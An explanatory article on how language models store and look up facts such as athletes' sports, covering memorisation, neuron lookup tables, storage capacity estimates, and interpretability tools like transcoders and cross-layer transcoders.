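Google DeepMind explain the difference in terms of microfeatures and macrofeatures. A microfeature describes an input so specifically that it is of little use for generalising. For example, "is Michael Jordan" is true of only one athlete. A macrofeature describes a general property that many inputs share, and it can help with new inputs if it is relevant to the task. The terms are modelled on statistical physics, where a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas and a macrostate gives only overall properties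 such as temperature and pressure.

The team illustrates this with two sets of coloured points. In one set the colours are random, so a learner has to memorise every point. In the other, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, and a new point's cluster is enough to predict its colour. "Is in cluster 4" is therefore a relevant macrofeature. The random set has microfeatures such as "is point 57", but its only macrofeature is the colour, which is what the learner has to predict.

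### From missing macrofeatures to a lookup table

The argument about fact lookup has four steps:

1. Looking up an athlete's sport from a name is close to pure memorisation.
2. In pure memorisation, a network has no relevant macrofeature until it has found the answer. "Plays basketball" is a macrofeature, but it is the answer, and "plays basketball and is taller than 6 feet 8" depends on it.
3. Every intermediate state must therefore represent either irrelevant macrofeatures or some combination of microfeatures. Pythia does carry irrelevant ones, such as "first name is George", through all five layers, but they don't explain how it finds the sport.
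4. These combinations of microfeatures have no simpler description of their own, so the only complete explanation is the table of names and answers.

The third step rests on an exact way of reading any neuron. Over a finite list of athletes, a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge represents

$$3 \times \text{is\_LeBron\_James} + 1 \times \text{is\_Aaron\_Judge} + \dots$$

Each neuron is then a lookup table, and the network's output is the sum of these tables. Training only has to make the sum correct. In the invented example below, each of three neurons pushes the answer towards basketball (positive) or baseball (negative), after a constant is subtracted for each neuron.

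| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | basketball |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | basketball |
| LeBron James | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | basketball |
| George Brett | −2 | 1 | −2 | −3 | baseball |
| Babe Ruth | 1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | baseball |
| Aaron Judge | −2 | −2 | 1 | −3 | baseball |

Each neuron points to the wrong sport for two of the six athletes, but their sum points to the right sport for all six. Neuron A points to basketball for Jordan, James and Ruth, who have nothing in common that would explain it, so the best available description of the neuron is its column of numbers.

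Networks that generalise can be read the same way if their list of inputs is finite. A neuron in an image classifier also has a table of outputs, one for each image, but "there is a vertical edge on the left" may describe that table much more briefly. Google DeepMind argue that neurons in a pure memorisation task have no such shorter description. They conclude that the only way to explain the lookup as a circuit (a graph of simple operations on meaningful quantities) is to write out the whole table.

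The researchers leave room for other kinds of explanation. The neurons might act like a large group of weak classifiers whose errors cancel, as in the example, but the researchers did not know how to search efficiently through hypotheses of this kind. Another option is to explain why a network gives an answer, rather than how, by tracing the answer back to the training data.

### Where the argument is weaker than it looks

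The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A network could give every athlete a dedicated neuron, like the AND gate for Michael Jordan. Such a network would contain only microfeatures, and a full description of it would be as long as the table, but a researcher could read and edit it one line at a time. The route from the name to "basketball" would pass through a meaningful intermediate step, "is Michael Jordan", as in the sparse account.

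Nanda and colleagues accept that a neuron per entity would be interpretable, but they think it would be very inefficient, and they see no strong reason for a model to learn a readable implementation over an unreadable one. Their argument therefore supports the conclusion that a network can memorise the table without readable parts and isn't rewarded for having them, but it doesn't show that such parts are impossible.

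The second step is also weaker for a stack of layers than for a single layer. One layer could look up "played for the Chicago Bulls" and the next could derive basketball from it. Many players share the team feature, so it is a relevant macrofeature for the second layer. Google DeepMind exclude this case by considering only features available at the point of lookup, but lookup in Pythia doesn't happen at a single point. The neuron effects for Michael Jordan's sport and team are nearly unrelated, so there is no sign that Pythia derives his sport from his team.

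Experiments on networks that memorise give the argument partial support. Nanda and colleagues trained toy networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. This task has no hidden regularities, and the team could generate as much data as they liked. They report that the networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, and they found no internal sparsity or meaningful intermediate states. They left these experiments out of the published study because the results were uniformly negative, so outsiders can't check the network sizes or the methods. The result is still relevant because this was the purest memorisation task the team tried.

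Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image classifiers on random labels. Networks that started from different random weights and memorised the same labels made different predictions on new images, unlike networks that had learned to generalise. The table of training examples therefore doesn't determine the function a network learns, as one would expect if many different sets of weights can fit the same table.

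Another of their findings fits the picture of a table less well. As the set of examples grew, a network could need to see each one *fewer* times before it had memorised them all, even when the examples had no structure in common. If networks stored every pair independently, it isn't clear why extra pairs would help.

### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Many real facts are not purely arbitrary. Google DeepMind uses the term "memorisation with rules of thumb" for tasks where earlier examples help somewhat but perfect performance still requires memorising exceptions. Adding "s" forms most English plurals, for example, but a learner has to memorise "children". Facts can also predict each other. If nearly all the blue points in a dataset are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses, a network can store colour and shape more efficiently together than separately.

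The athletes' sports belong partly in this category. The probes showed that some name tokens hint at a sport, and a name's cultural origin might too. A researcher can reasonably look for macrofeatures that capture these regularities. The argument about pure memorisation then applies to what the regularities don't predict.

But a network can store exceptions in the same neurons it uses for general computation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised wrong answers in reasoning tasks, such as "3536+4028=6108" (the correct sum is 7564). The models stored these answers by slightly changing the activations of particular neurons while keeping the overall pattern of the general computation. Restoring the activations from before memorisation sharply reduced accuracy on the memorised answers, but accuracy on ordinary problems returned to 100%. A general description of such a neuron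 can be right for almost every input and still miss the exceptions that the neuron helps to store.

### Counting what the weights can hold

The objection to storing each entity in its own neuron is that it uses too many neurons. Pythia's five layers could store about 50,000 entities this way, so the 1,500 athletes would need only 3% of the neurons. Any pressure to share neurons must therefore come from everything else the layers have to store.

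We can estimate how much the weights could hold from the number of bits a model stores per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly. GPT-2-style models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter and uses a range of 2 to 4.

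The biographies also give a realistic size for one person's entry. Each person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. (The working city follows from the employer.) Specifying one combination takes

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 48 \text{ bits}.$$

Recording which of the 160 million possible names belong to the 10 million people adds about 4 bits, for a total of about 52 bits per person.

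The residual stream of Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, so each MLP neuron has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights. At 2 bits per weight, a neuron could store about 10,000 bits, enough for nearly 200 biographies. A neuron dedicated to one person would use about half a percent of this capacity.

| Storage scheme | Bits per parameter | People stored in five layers |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per person | not applicable | about 50,000 |
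| Shared neurons, 1,000 exposures | 2 | about 10 million |
| Shared neurons, 100 exposures | 1 | about 5 million |
| Shared neurons, 100 exposures, mostly junk text | 0.05 | about 230,000 |

The last row uses Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that training on seven parts useless text to one part useful text cuts the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Even then, shared neurons store more than four times as many people as dedicated neurons do.

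These figures are rough because they apply a rate measured on whole models to five layers of one model. The weights also do more than store facts, and facts can be stored outside MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li found nearly the same capacity after 1,000 exposures in models with no MLP layers at all. But the gap is large enough that a dedicated neuron for *every* entity is unlikely. The count is still consistent with a mixture, since dedicated neurons for the 5,000 most famous people would take up a tenth of the five layers and leave the rest to be shared.

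### What efficient fact-storing layers look like inside

Several groups have written down weights that store facts at close to the best possible rate, so it is possible to see what efficient storage can look like. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix. Let $e_x$ be the vector for name $x$, of length 1, and let $u_{f(x)}$ be the vector for its answer. The matrix adds up one term for each fact:

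$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top}.$$

Multiplying it by the vector for one name gives

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\,u_{f(x')}.$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from other facts. If the name vectors are exactly perpendicular, there is no interference, but $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ names. If the vectors are random and nearly perpendicular, the interference mostly cancels, and the matrix can store $d^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors, when each name has its own answer.

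An MLP can store more because it can be wider than $d$ and its nonlinearity can suppress interference. In the basic version of their construction, Nichani and colleagues choose the input weights $w_i$ of each of the $m$ neurons at random. They then set its output vector to

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,h_k(w_i \cdot e_x),$$

where $h_k$ is a fixed polynomial of degree $k$. The layer's output is approximately

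$$\sum_{x'} (e_x \cdot e_{x'})^k\,u_{f(x')}.$$

The power $k$ makes small overlaps much smaller. With $k=3$, two name vectors with a dot product of 0.1 interfere by only 0.001. The number of facts the layer can store grows almost in proportion to its parameter count.

This layer is neither sparse nor readable. The input weights are random numbers, and each output vector blends the answers for every fact in the table. Removing one neuron would slightly weaken recall of every fact without deleting any.

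Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler design with the same character. Their layer is gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the input. Both readings use random weights, and the output weights again come from a sum over all the facts. For $F$ facts and evenly spread name and answer vectors, the correct answer beats every competitor by at least

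$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the other term is cross-talk from the other facts. The layer works as long as the signal is larger, so the number of parameters, which is proportional to $md$, only has to grow like $F \log F$. No design can do better than that by more than a constant factor. Garcia and colleagues note that models of storage with facts in individual neurons fall short of this rate.

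They also prove that, under a mild condition, any gated MLP is exactly equal to a sum over its stored examples, each weighted by its similarity to the input. Like the lookup-table reading of a neuron, this result holds for both readable and unreadable layers, so we can't use it to determine which kind a trained model has.

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built a layer with an intermediate step. An encoder maps each name to a short code for its answer, and a linear decoder expands the code into the full answer vector. For well-separated answers, the code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. But the code is a random projection of the answer vector, so a reader can't interpret its individual entries.

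#### An efficient layer that is sparse

A special case in the same paper shows that efficient storage doesn't have to be dense. Suppose that every first name and every surname has its own perpendicular direction, and that the input for a full name is the first-name direction minus the surname direction. Dugan and colleagues give the layer one gated neuron for each direction:

$$\mathrm{enc}(x) = \sum_p \mathrm{ReLU}(x_p)\,(A x)_p.$$

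For Michael Jordan, the ReLU leaves only the "Michael" neuron active. That neuron multiplies its gate value of 1 by its other reading of the input, which is a single stored weight for "Jordan" with its sign reversed. The layer therefore works like a directory with a page for each first name and a line for each surname. Only one neuron is active per name, and every stored weight has a clear meaning, yet the number of parameters is still within a constant factor of the minimum. Producing a whole code instead of one number takes one copy of this layer for each entry.

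The trick depends on the vectors for name parts being perpendicular, and a residual stream has room for relatively few perpendicular vectors. For general inputs, Dugan and colleagues use random gates and lose the readable structure. Efficient storage creates pressure towards density only when the input vectors are also crowded.

#### What trained layers do

None of these designs describes Pythia, because trained MLPs are more efficient than constructed ones. Dugan and colleagues needed about 20 times as many parameters as a trained layer to store the same facts, and the best version from Garcia and colleagues needed 6 to 10 times as many. A trained layer must therefore use something that the formulas leave out. The later paper analyses constructed layers in one-layer transformers and leaves pretrained language models to future work.

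Garcia and colleagues also found a reason why a layer inside a transformer can't store facts right up to its capacity. The layer receives a slightly noisy version of each name from attention, so the right answer has to score clearly higher than the others. A layer that barely separates the answers on clean inputs fails when used with the rest of the transformer.

A small trained model provides direct evidence about width. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple stories, whose very wide MLP layers allow only a limited number of neurons to be active at once. The neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, and a median of 12 neurons could reproduce an individual prediction. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed the sparse MLP into an ordinary dense one, superposition appeared.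 Training can therefore produce readable neurons when the architecture provides enough of them and enforces sparsity. However, simple stories require little knowledge of named people, so this model provides little evidence about large tables of facts.

### When training examples become features

Dense neurons might still hide a simple structure. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found such a case in a toy model that squeezes its input into a few hidden dimensions and then reconstructs it:

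$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

The inputs had 10,000 features, each zero 99.9% of the time. In the simplest version, the hidden layer had two dimensions, so the researchers could plot everything in it. They varied the number of training examples, $T$.

When Henighan and colleagues trained a model on few examples, the directions of the 10,000 features looked randomly scattered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The model had given each example its own direction, which the researchers call a "single data point feature". With many examples, this polygon disappeared and five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, while the model mostly ignored the rest. Between these extremes, the hidden layer was hard to interpret in terms of either data points or general features, and the error on new data rose before it fell.

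A feature that represents a single training example is a microfeature in superposition, which means it shares neurons with other features. Henighan and colleagues point out that memorised texts are ideal candidates for this sharing because no two of them occur at the same time. Memorisation can therefore look messy in one set of units and tidy in another, so unreadable neurons are weaker evidence that no readable structure exists. However, the toy model only has to reproduce its input, so it doesn't show how neurons could turn a feature's direction into an arbitrary attribute. The researchers also expect their account of memorisation to be too simple for real networks.

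Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main pattern, but his models needed about 20,000 examples to learn general features, compared with 5,000 in the original. The two-dimensional models switched to general features once each feature appeared roughly ten times in the data. He also repeated one training example five times in a set of 30,000. The model then learned four general features and represented the repeated example at the fifth corner of the pentagon, so a model can contain both general features and features for single examples.

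Repetition also makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. In an online discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, one reader objected that a Bible verse found in many documents is a genuine feature of the data, so learning it isn't really memorisation. The same is true of a famous athlete. In a table of athletes and their sports, Michael Jordan fills one row, and an "is Michael Jordan" feature is useless for any other row. In ordinary text he appears in many documents, and recognising him helps to predict his team, his league and his films. Training a language model may therefore favour representing him as a unit, in a way that training a network only on the table would not.

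## How a transcoder rewrites an MLP as feature-to-feature mappings

If a language model represents Michael Jordan as a unit, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on an MLP layer's input might contain a feature for him, and another trained on the layer's output might contain a feature for basketball. These features would identify what the model represents before and after the layer, but the computation connecting them would still run through all the layer's neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) notes that a sparse correspondence between those neurons and the SAE features is not guaranteed.

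The neuron sum shows where the trouble lies. Let $d$ be the direction of the Michael Jordan feature and $e$ the direction that the basketball feature reads. If the first feature grows slightly, the input to the second changes at the rate

$$\sum_i (e \cdot v_i)\;\sigma'(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\;(k_i \cdot d),$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$. The slope $\sigma'$ depends on the whole input $x$. With ReLU it is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the rest, so a different set of neurons carries the connection on each prompt.

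In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. It doesn't show whether English surnames would also do so, or whether the Polish feature could be active on other prompts without having that effect. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but hides how much the connection matters on any one prompt.

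### The transcoder

A transcoder gets around the neurons by imitating the whole layer. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, $f^{\text{enc}}_i$, which determines what activates the feature. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, $f^{\text{dec}}_i$, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The two $b$ terms are learned constants.

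This is the formula of an ordinary MLP layer. The differences are the width and the training loss, which for one input is

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i(x)|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the transcoder gives up for sparsity. The number of active features would measure sparsity more directly, but it changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers still report the average number of active features, called L0. An SAE can have the same encoder, decoder and penalty, but its error term compares the output with the SAE's own input.

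Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each transcoder uses 24,576 features to approximate an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons. Two earlier proposals had described transcoders without exploring them, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits* developed them in parallel.

A transcoder replaces one nonlinear layer with another. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits* defends this by arguing that a transcoder's connections carry over between inputs. If one feature is the main cause of a later feature's activity on one prompt, it will usually activate that feature on other prompts too, unless features with opposing weights are also active. There is no similar reason to expect a connection that passes through thousands of partly active neurons to carry over.

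### Separating the prompt from the weights

The main result of Dunefsky and colleagues is an exact form for these connections. Take feature $i$ in the transcoder for layer $\ell$ and feature $j$ in the transcoder for a later layer, both at the same token position. Before the ReLU, feature $j$ computes the dot product of $f^{\text{enc}}_j$ with the residual stream, plus a constant. The residual stream is a sum of everything earlier layers have written, so MLP layer $\ell$ contributes

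$$f^{\text{enc}}_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; f^{\text{enc}}_j \cdot \mathrm{TC}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\bigl(f^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot f^{\text{enc}}_j\bigr) + \text{constant}.$$

The share that belongs to feature $i$ is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{\bigl(f^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot f^{\text{enc}}_j\bigr)}_{\text{the same for every input}}.$$

Suppose the fixed product between a Michael Jordan feature and a later basketball feature is 0.5. On a prompt where the first feature has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the input of the second. On a prompt about Babe Ruth, its activation is 0 and it adds nothing. The product is 0.5 in both cases, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

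The formula describes what feature $i$ adds to feature $j$'s input before the ReLU, so feature $j$ may still be inactive if its total input is too low. The formula also uses the transcoder in place of the MLP, so any error in the transcoder's approximation carries over. Models normalise the residual stream before each MLP layer, which rescales all contributions by an amount that depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat that scale as a constant, estimated separately for each prompt.

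Attention needs an extra term, because the token "Michael" can affect a feature at "Jordan" only through an attention head. If $s$ is the earlier position, the contribution through one head is

$$\text{attention weight} \times \bigl(W_{OV}^{\top} f^{\text{enc}}_j\bigr) \cdot x_s,$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the fixed matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The expression in brackets acts as an encoder vector for the earlier position, so the same analysis can continue from there. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights as given. Their method can show what the head copied from "Michael" but not why it attended to "Michael".

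To explain a feature on one prompt, researchers rank the earlier features and attention heads by these contributions, keep the largest, and repeat this for each one they kept until they reach the input tokens. Researchers later used the same principle to build larger graphs of recall.

### Reading weights as words

Researchers can translate the ends of such a path into tokens. The dot product of an encoder vector with a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token as it enters the model, measures how strongly the token directly activates the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these values a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest values were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames. At the other end, the dot product of a decoder vector with a token's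 output weights measures how much the feature raises that token's score.

In principle, a stored fact could be read off this way. A Michael Jordan feature would have a high value for "Jordan", a high value for "Michael" when read through an attention head, and a decoder that raises "basketball". The bias also determines whether the feature needs both parts of the name. If each part adds 1, the feature needs both when the bias is −1 but only one when the bias is 0. The two lists of tokens look the same in either case.

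De-embeddings work best in the first layer. In later layers, an encoder's input consists mostly of earlier layers' outputs, so Dunefsky and colleagues traced later features back to first-layer features and examined the de-embeddings of those.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP's output with each one's output and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers chose the learning rate by testing on transcoders and then used it for both.

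They also compared the interpretability of 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They shuffled the features and looked at the text that activated each one most. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's to be interpretable, too small a difference to show that either kind is more interpretable. Of the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder responded to a single token regardless of context.

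These tests provide little evidence about stored facts. The next-token loss is an average over ordinary web text, where any one athlete is rare, so a transcoder could fail to reproduce the sports of hundreds of athletes with little effect on the loss. Training used only 60 million tokens, and many of the people a model stores facts about would hardly appear in a sample of that size.

### Nine blind case studies

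A researcher who already knows what a feature responds to may notice only the connections that fit. To guard against this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out from the circuits alone what activated each one. They could use activations on prompts identified by number, but couldn't read the text. In most of the studies, they also avoided looking at which first-layer features were active, because those nearly reveal the prompt.

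For one feature, the strongest inputs at the current token were first-layer features for semicolons. Attention heads brought in features for years, an opening parenthesis and surnames. The researchers guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and confirmed this from the text.

They counted five successes, two partial successes and two failures. One success was a correct prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. In one failure, which is relevant to facts, they concluded from the weights that a feature responded to "biology" as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics.

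A feature for the word "caught" had an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" but only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations became 16.45 and 9.00. The feature's general label still fitted, but the transcoders had lost most of the distinction between the two uses.

### The greater-than circuit

The longest case study concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found that MLP layer 10 was important for this behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts with the starting year 17YY and looked for the transcoder features in that layer whose activations varied most.

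Those features received their input from first-layer features for two-digit numbers through a single attention head in layer 9. Each responded to starting years in a certain range and raised the scores of later years. The fixed weights alone were enough to identify the same kind of input, even though only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

The researchers then set everything in the layer to zero except the $k$ features or neurons that varied most. They scored the result by the total probability on later years minus the total on the starting year and earlier ones. With fewer than 24 units kept, the transcoder scored higher than the neurons. The 24th feature raised all years about equally and caused a sharp drop in the score, which disappeared when they removed that feature. Recovering most of the model's performance required only a handful of features but many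 more neurons, although the transcoder never fully matched the original layer.

A few features can cover greater-than, however, because it is a rule, and a description like "starting years in the forties" applies to ten inputs. No similar description picks out the athletes who play baseball. None of the nine blind studies tested factual recall either. The closest they came was a citation circuit with a surname feature that received input from separate first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames.

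These results all date from 2024 and come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers still use transcoders of this kind, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used a set with 163,840 features per layer. But the advantage of transcoders over neurons has since become less certain. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) matched a model's predictions more closely with a pruned set of its own neurons, after a small learned correction, than with transcoders.

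### Two dictionaries for four athletes

Even a transcoder with readable features could store the same facts in more than one way. Suppose an MLP looks up facts about two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and two baseball players, George Brett and Babe Ruth. Earlier layers have already given each full name its own unit vector, perpendicular to the others. For each name, the MLP outputs the direction for the player's sport plus 0.4 times a direction for facts specific to him. These output directions are also perpendicular to one another, and all biases are zero.

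An entity dictionary has one feature per athlete. The encoder vector is his name vector and the decoder vector is the complete output for him. An attribute dictionary has one feature per sport. The encoder vector of its basketball feature is

$$f^{\text{enc}}_{\text{basketball}} = e_{\text{Jordan}} + e_{\text{Duncan}},$$

which gives 1 for either player and 0 for the other two. The decoder that minimises the error is the average of the two players' outputs. On Jordan's name, the outputs are as follows.

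| | Basketball | Jordan's own facts | Duncan's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Entity dictionary | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attribute dictionary | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For Jordan, the attribute dictionary outputs the correct sport, but it outputs his personal facts and Duncan's at half strength each. Its squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$, about 7% of the output's squared length. A third option is to store the sport and the personal facts in separate features. The last column below is the sum of activations that the loss multiplies by $\lambda$, after rescaling every decoder vector to length 1.

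| Dictionary | Width | L0 | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Attribute | 2 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Separate features for sport and person | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.40 |

The entity dictionary has the lowest loss at any $\lambda$ that leaves the attribute features active. The third dictionary is just as accurate but has a larger penalty, even though it is the only one that represents both the sport and the person. The loss doesn't depend on width, so if the players had no facts of their own, the entity and attribute dictionaries would have the same loss and training could produce either one.

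The number of features in a transcoder's dictionary also affects how specific those features are. A transcoder with 24,576 features for everything in a layer's input has no room for most named people, so it must group some of them or leave them in its reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues observed a related effect, in which larger dictionaries tended to have narrower features. They wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve. Whether a researcher finds a feature for basketball players or one for Michael Jordan may therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

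#### A clean label over a memorised list

The basketball feature in the example would pass the usual checks, because basketball players' names would activate it most and its decoder promotes "basketball". But its encoder is just the sum of its members' name vectors. With 300 players, it would be a sum of 300 vectors, and the feature would not activate for a new player until training added his name. A full description of how the feature recognises its members is therefore as long as the table of players, even though its label is short.

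Another feature could have the same label and the same activations without storing any list. Its encoder might read a basketball direction written by an earlier layer, in which case the lookup took place in that layer. A researcher can tell the two features apart by tracing their inputs. The feature that stores a list has many connections from individual names, while the other has one strong connection from an earlier basketball feature. The biology case shows that such a trace can stop at the first member of a list.

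A single encoder vector can't hold an arbitrarily long list. If the name vectors are random instead of exactly perpendicular, the sum of $N$ of them in $n$ dimensions typically gives a non-member a reading with a magnitude of about $\sqrt{N/n}$. For 100 players in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 0.36, compared with about 1 for a member. Training can find a better vector than the plain sum, but the names still have to share the same 768 dimensions.

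The example also assumed that each full name already had its own vector. A transcoder feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum, just as a neuron does, so if it reads first names and surnames separately, the argument about swapped names applies to it too. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point about addition, where a "sum is 5" feature that responds to 1+4 and 2+3 must also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. They found intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, which solve this problem. Entity features could do the same for names, with attribute features in a later layer reading from them.

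### Features that write to several layers

The transcoders described so far each imitate a single MLP layer, but a model may build up one feature over several layers. In Pythia 2.8B, looking up a sport took five MLP layers, and later ones seemed to amplify the result. Separate transcoders would represent the sport again in each of these layers, and a researcher would have to recognise the copies as parts of one feature.

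Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders, a family of dictionaries, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) says their original purpose was to resolve cross-layer superposition, in which a model distributes a feature over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues belongs to this family. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

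Let $r^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that the features of layer $\ell$ read, and $m^{\ell}$ the output of the original MLP there. The CLT computes

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,r^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The matrix $W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}$ contains the vectors that the features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$, so a feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it can reach. A basketball feature that reads at layer 3 can account for part of the outputs of layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 with a single activation.

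Training covers all layers at once and minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat m^{\ell} - m^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\,a^{\ell}_i\bigr),$$

where $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ end to end and $c$ is a constant. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes closer to a count. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents the CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoders.

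Ameisen and colleagues give another reason for using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In many models the residual stream grows across layers, and normalisation shrinks whatever an early layer wrote, so the model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to follow, but merging the steps can hide work that the model does in sequence.

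Training a dictionary across layers doesn't guarantee that its features will span them. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders, one or two layers on average effectively drive each feature's activation, even when its decoder weights are spread evenly across layers. This finding doesn't directly apply to CLTs, because a CLT feature reads from only one layer by design, while a crosscoder feature can read from several.

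CLTs also leave part of each MLP's output unexplained. The largest CLT Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, includes much smaller CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which have L0 values of 10 and 22.5 and each explain about 75% of the variance.

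The split between activation and fixed weight still holds for a CLT. The fixed weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ now adds up everything $s$ writes before $t$ reads:

$$V_{st} = \Bigl(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} f^{\text{dec}}_{s\to\ell}\Bigr)\cdot f^{\text{enc}}_t.$$

These weights in principle map every entity feature to every attribute feature, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them without ever being active together. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the largest positive weights in a sample, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

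Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made the list much easier to interpret. It also put some connections with extremely small weights at the top because their features often occur together. The ranking therefore depends on the text as well as the weights, so a link between a player and his sport could rank highly partly because the two appear in the same passages.

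## Fact retrieval as traced in attribution graphs

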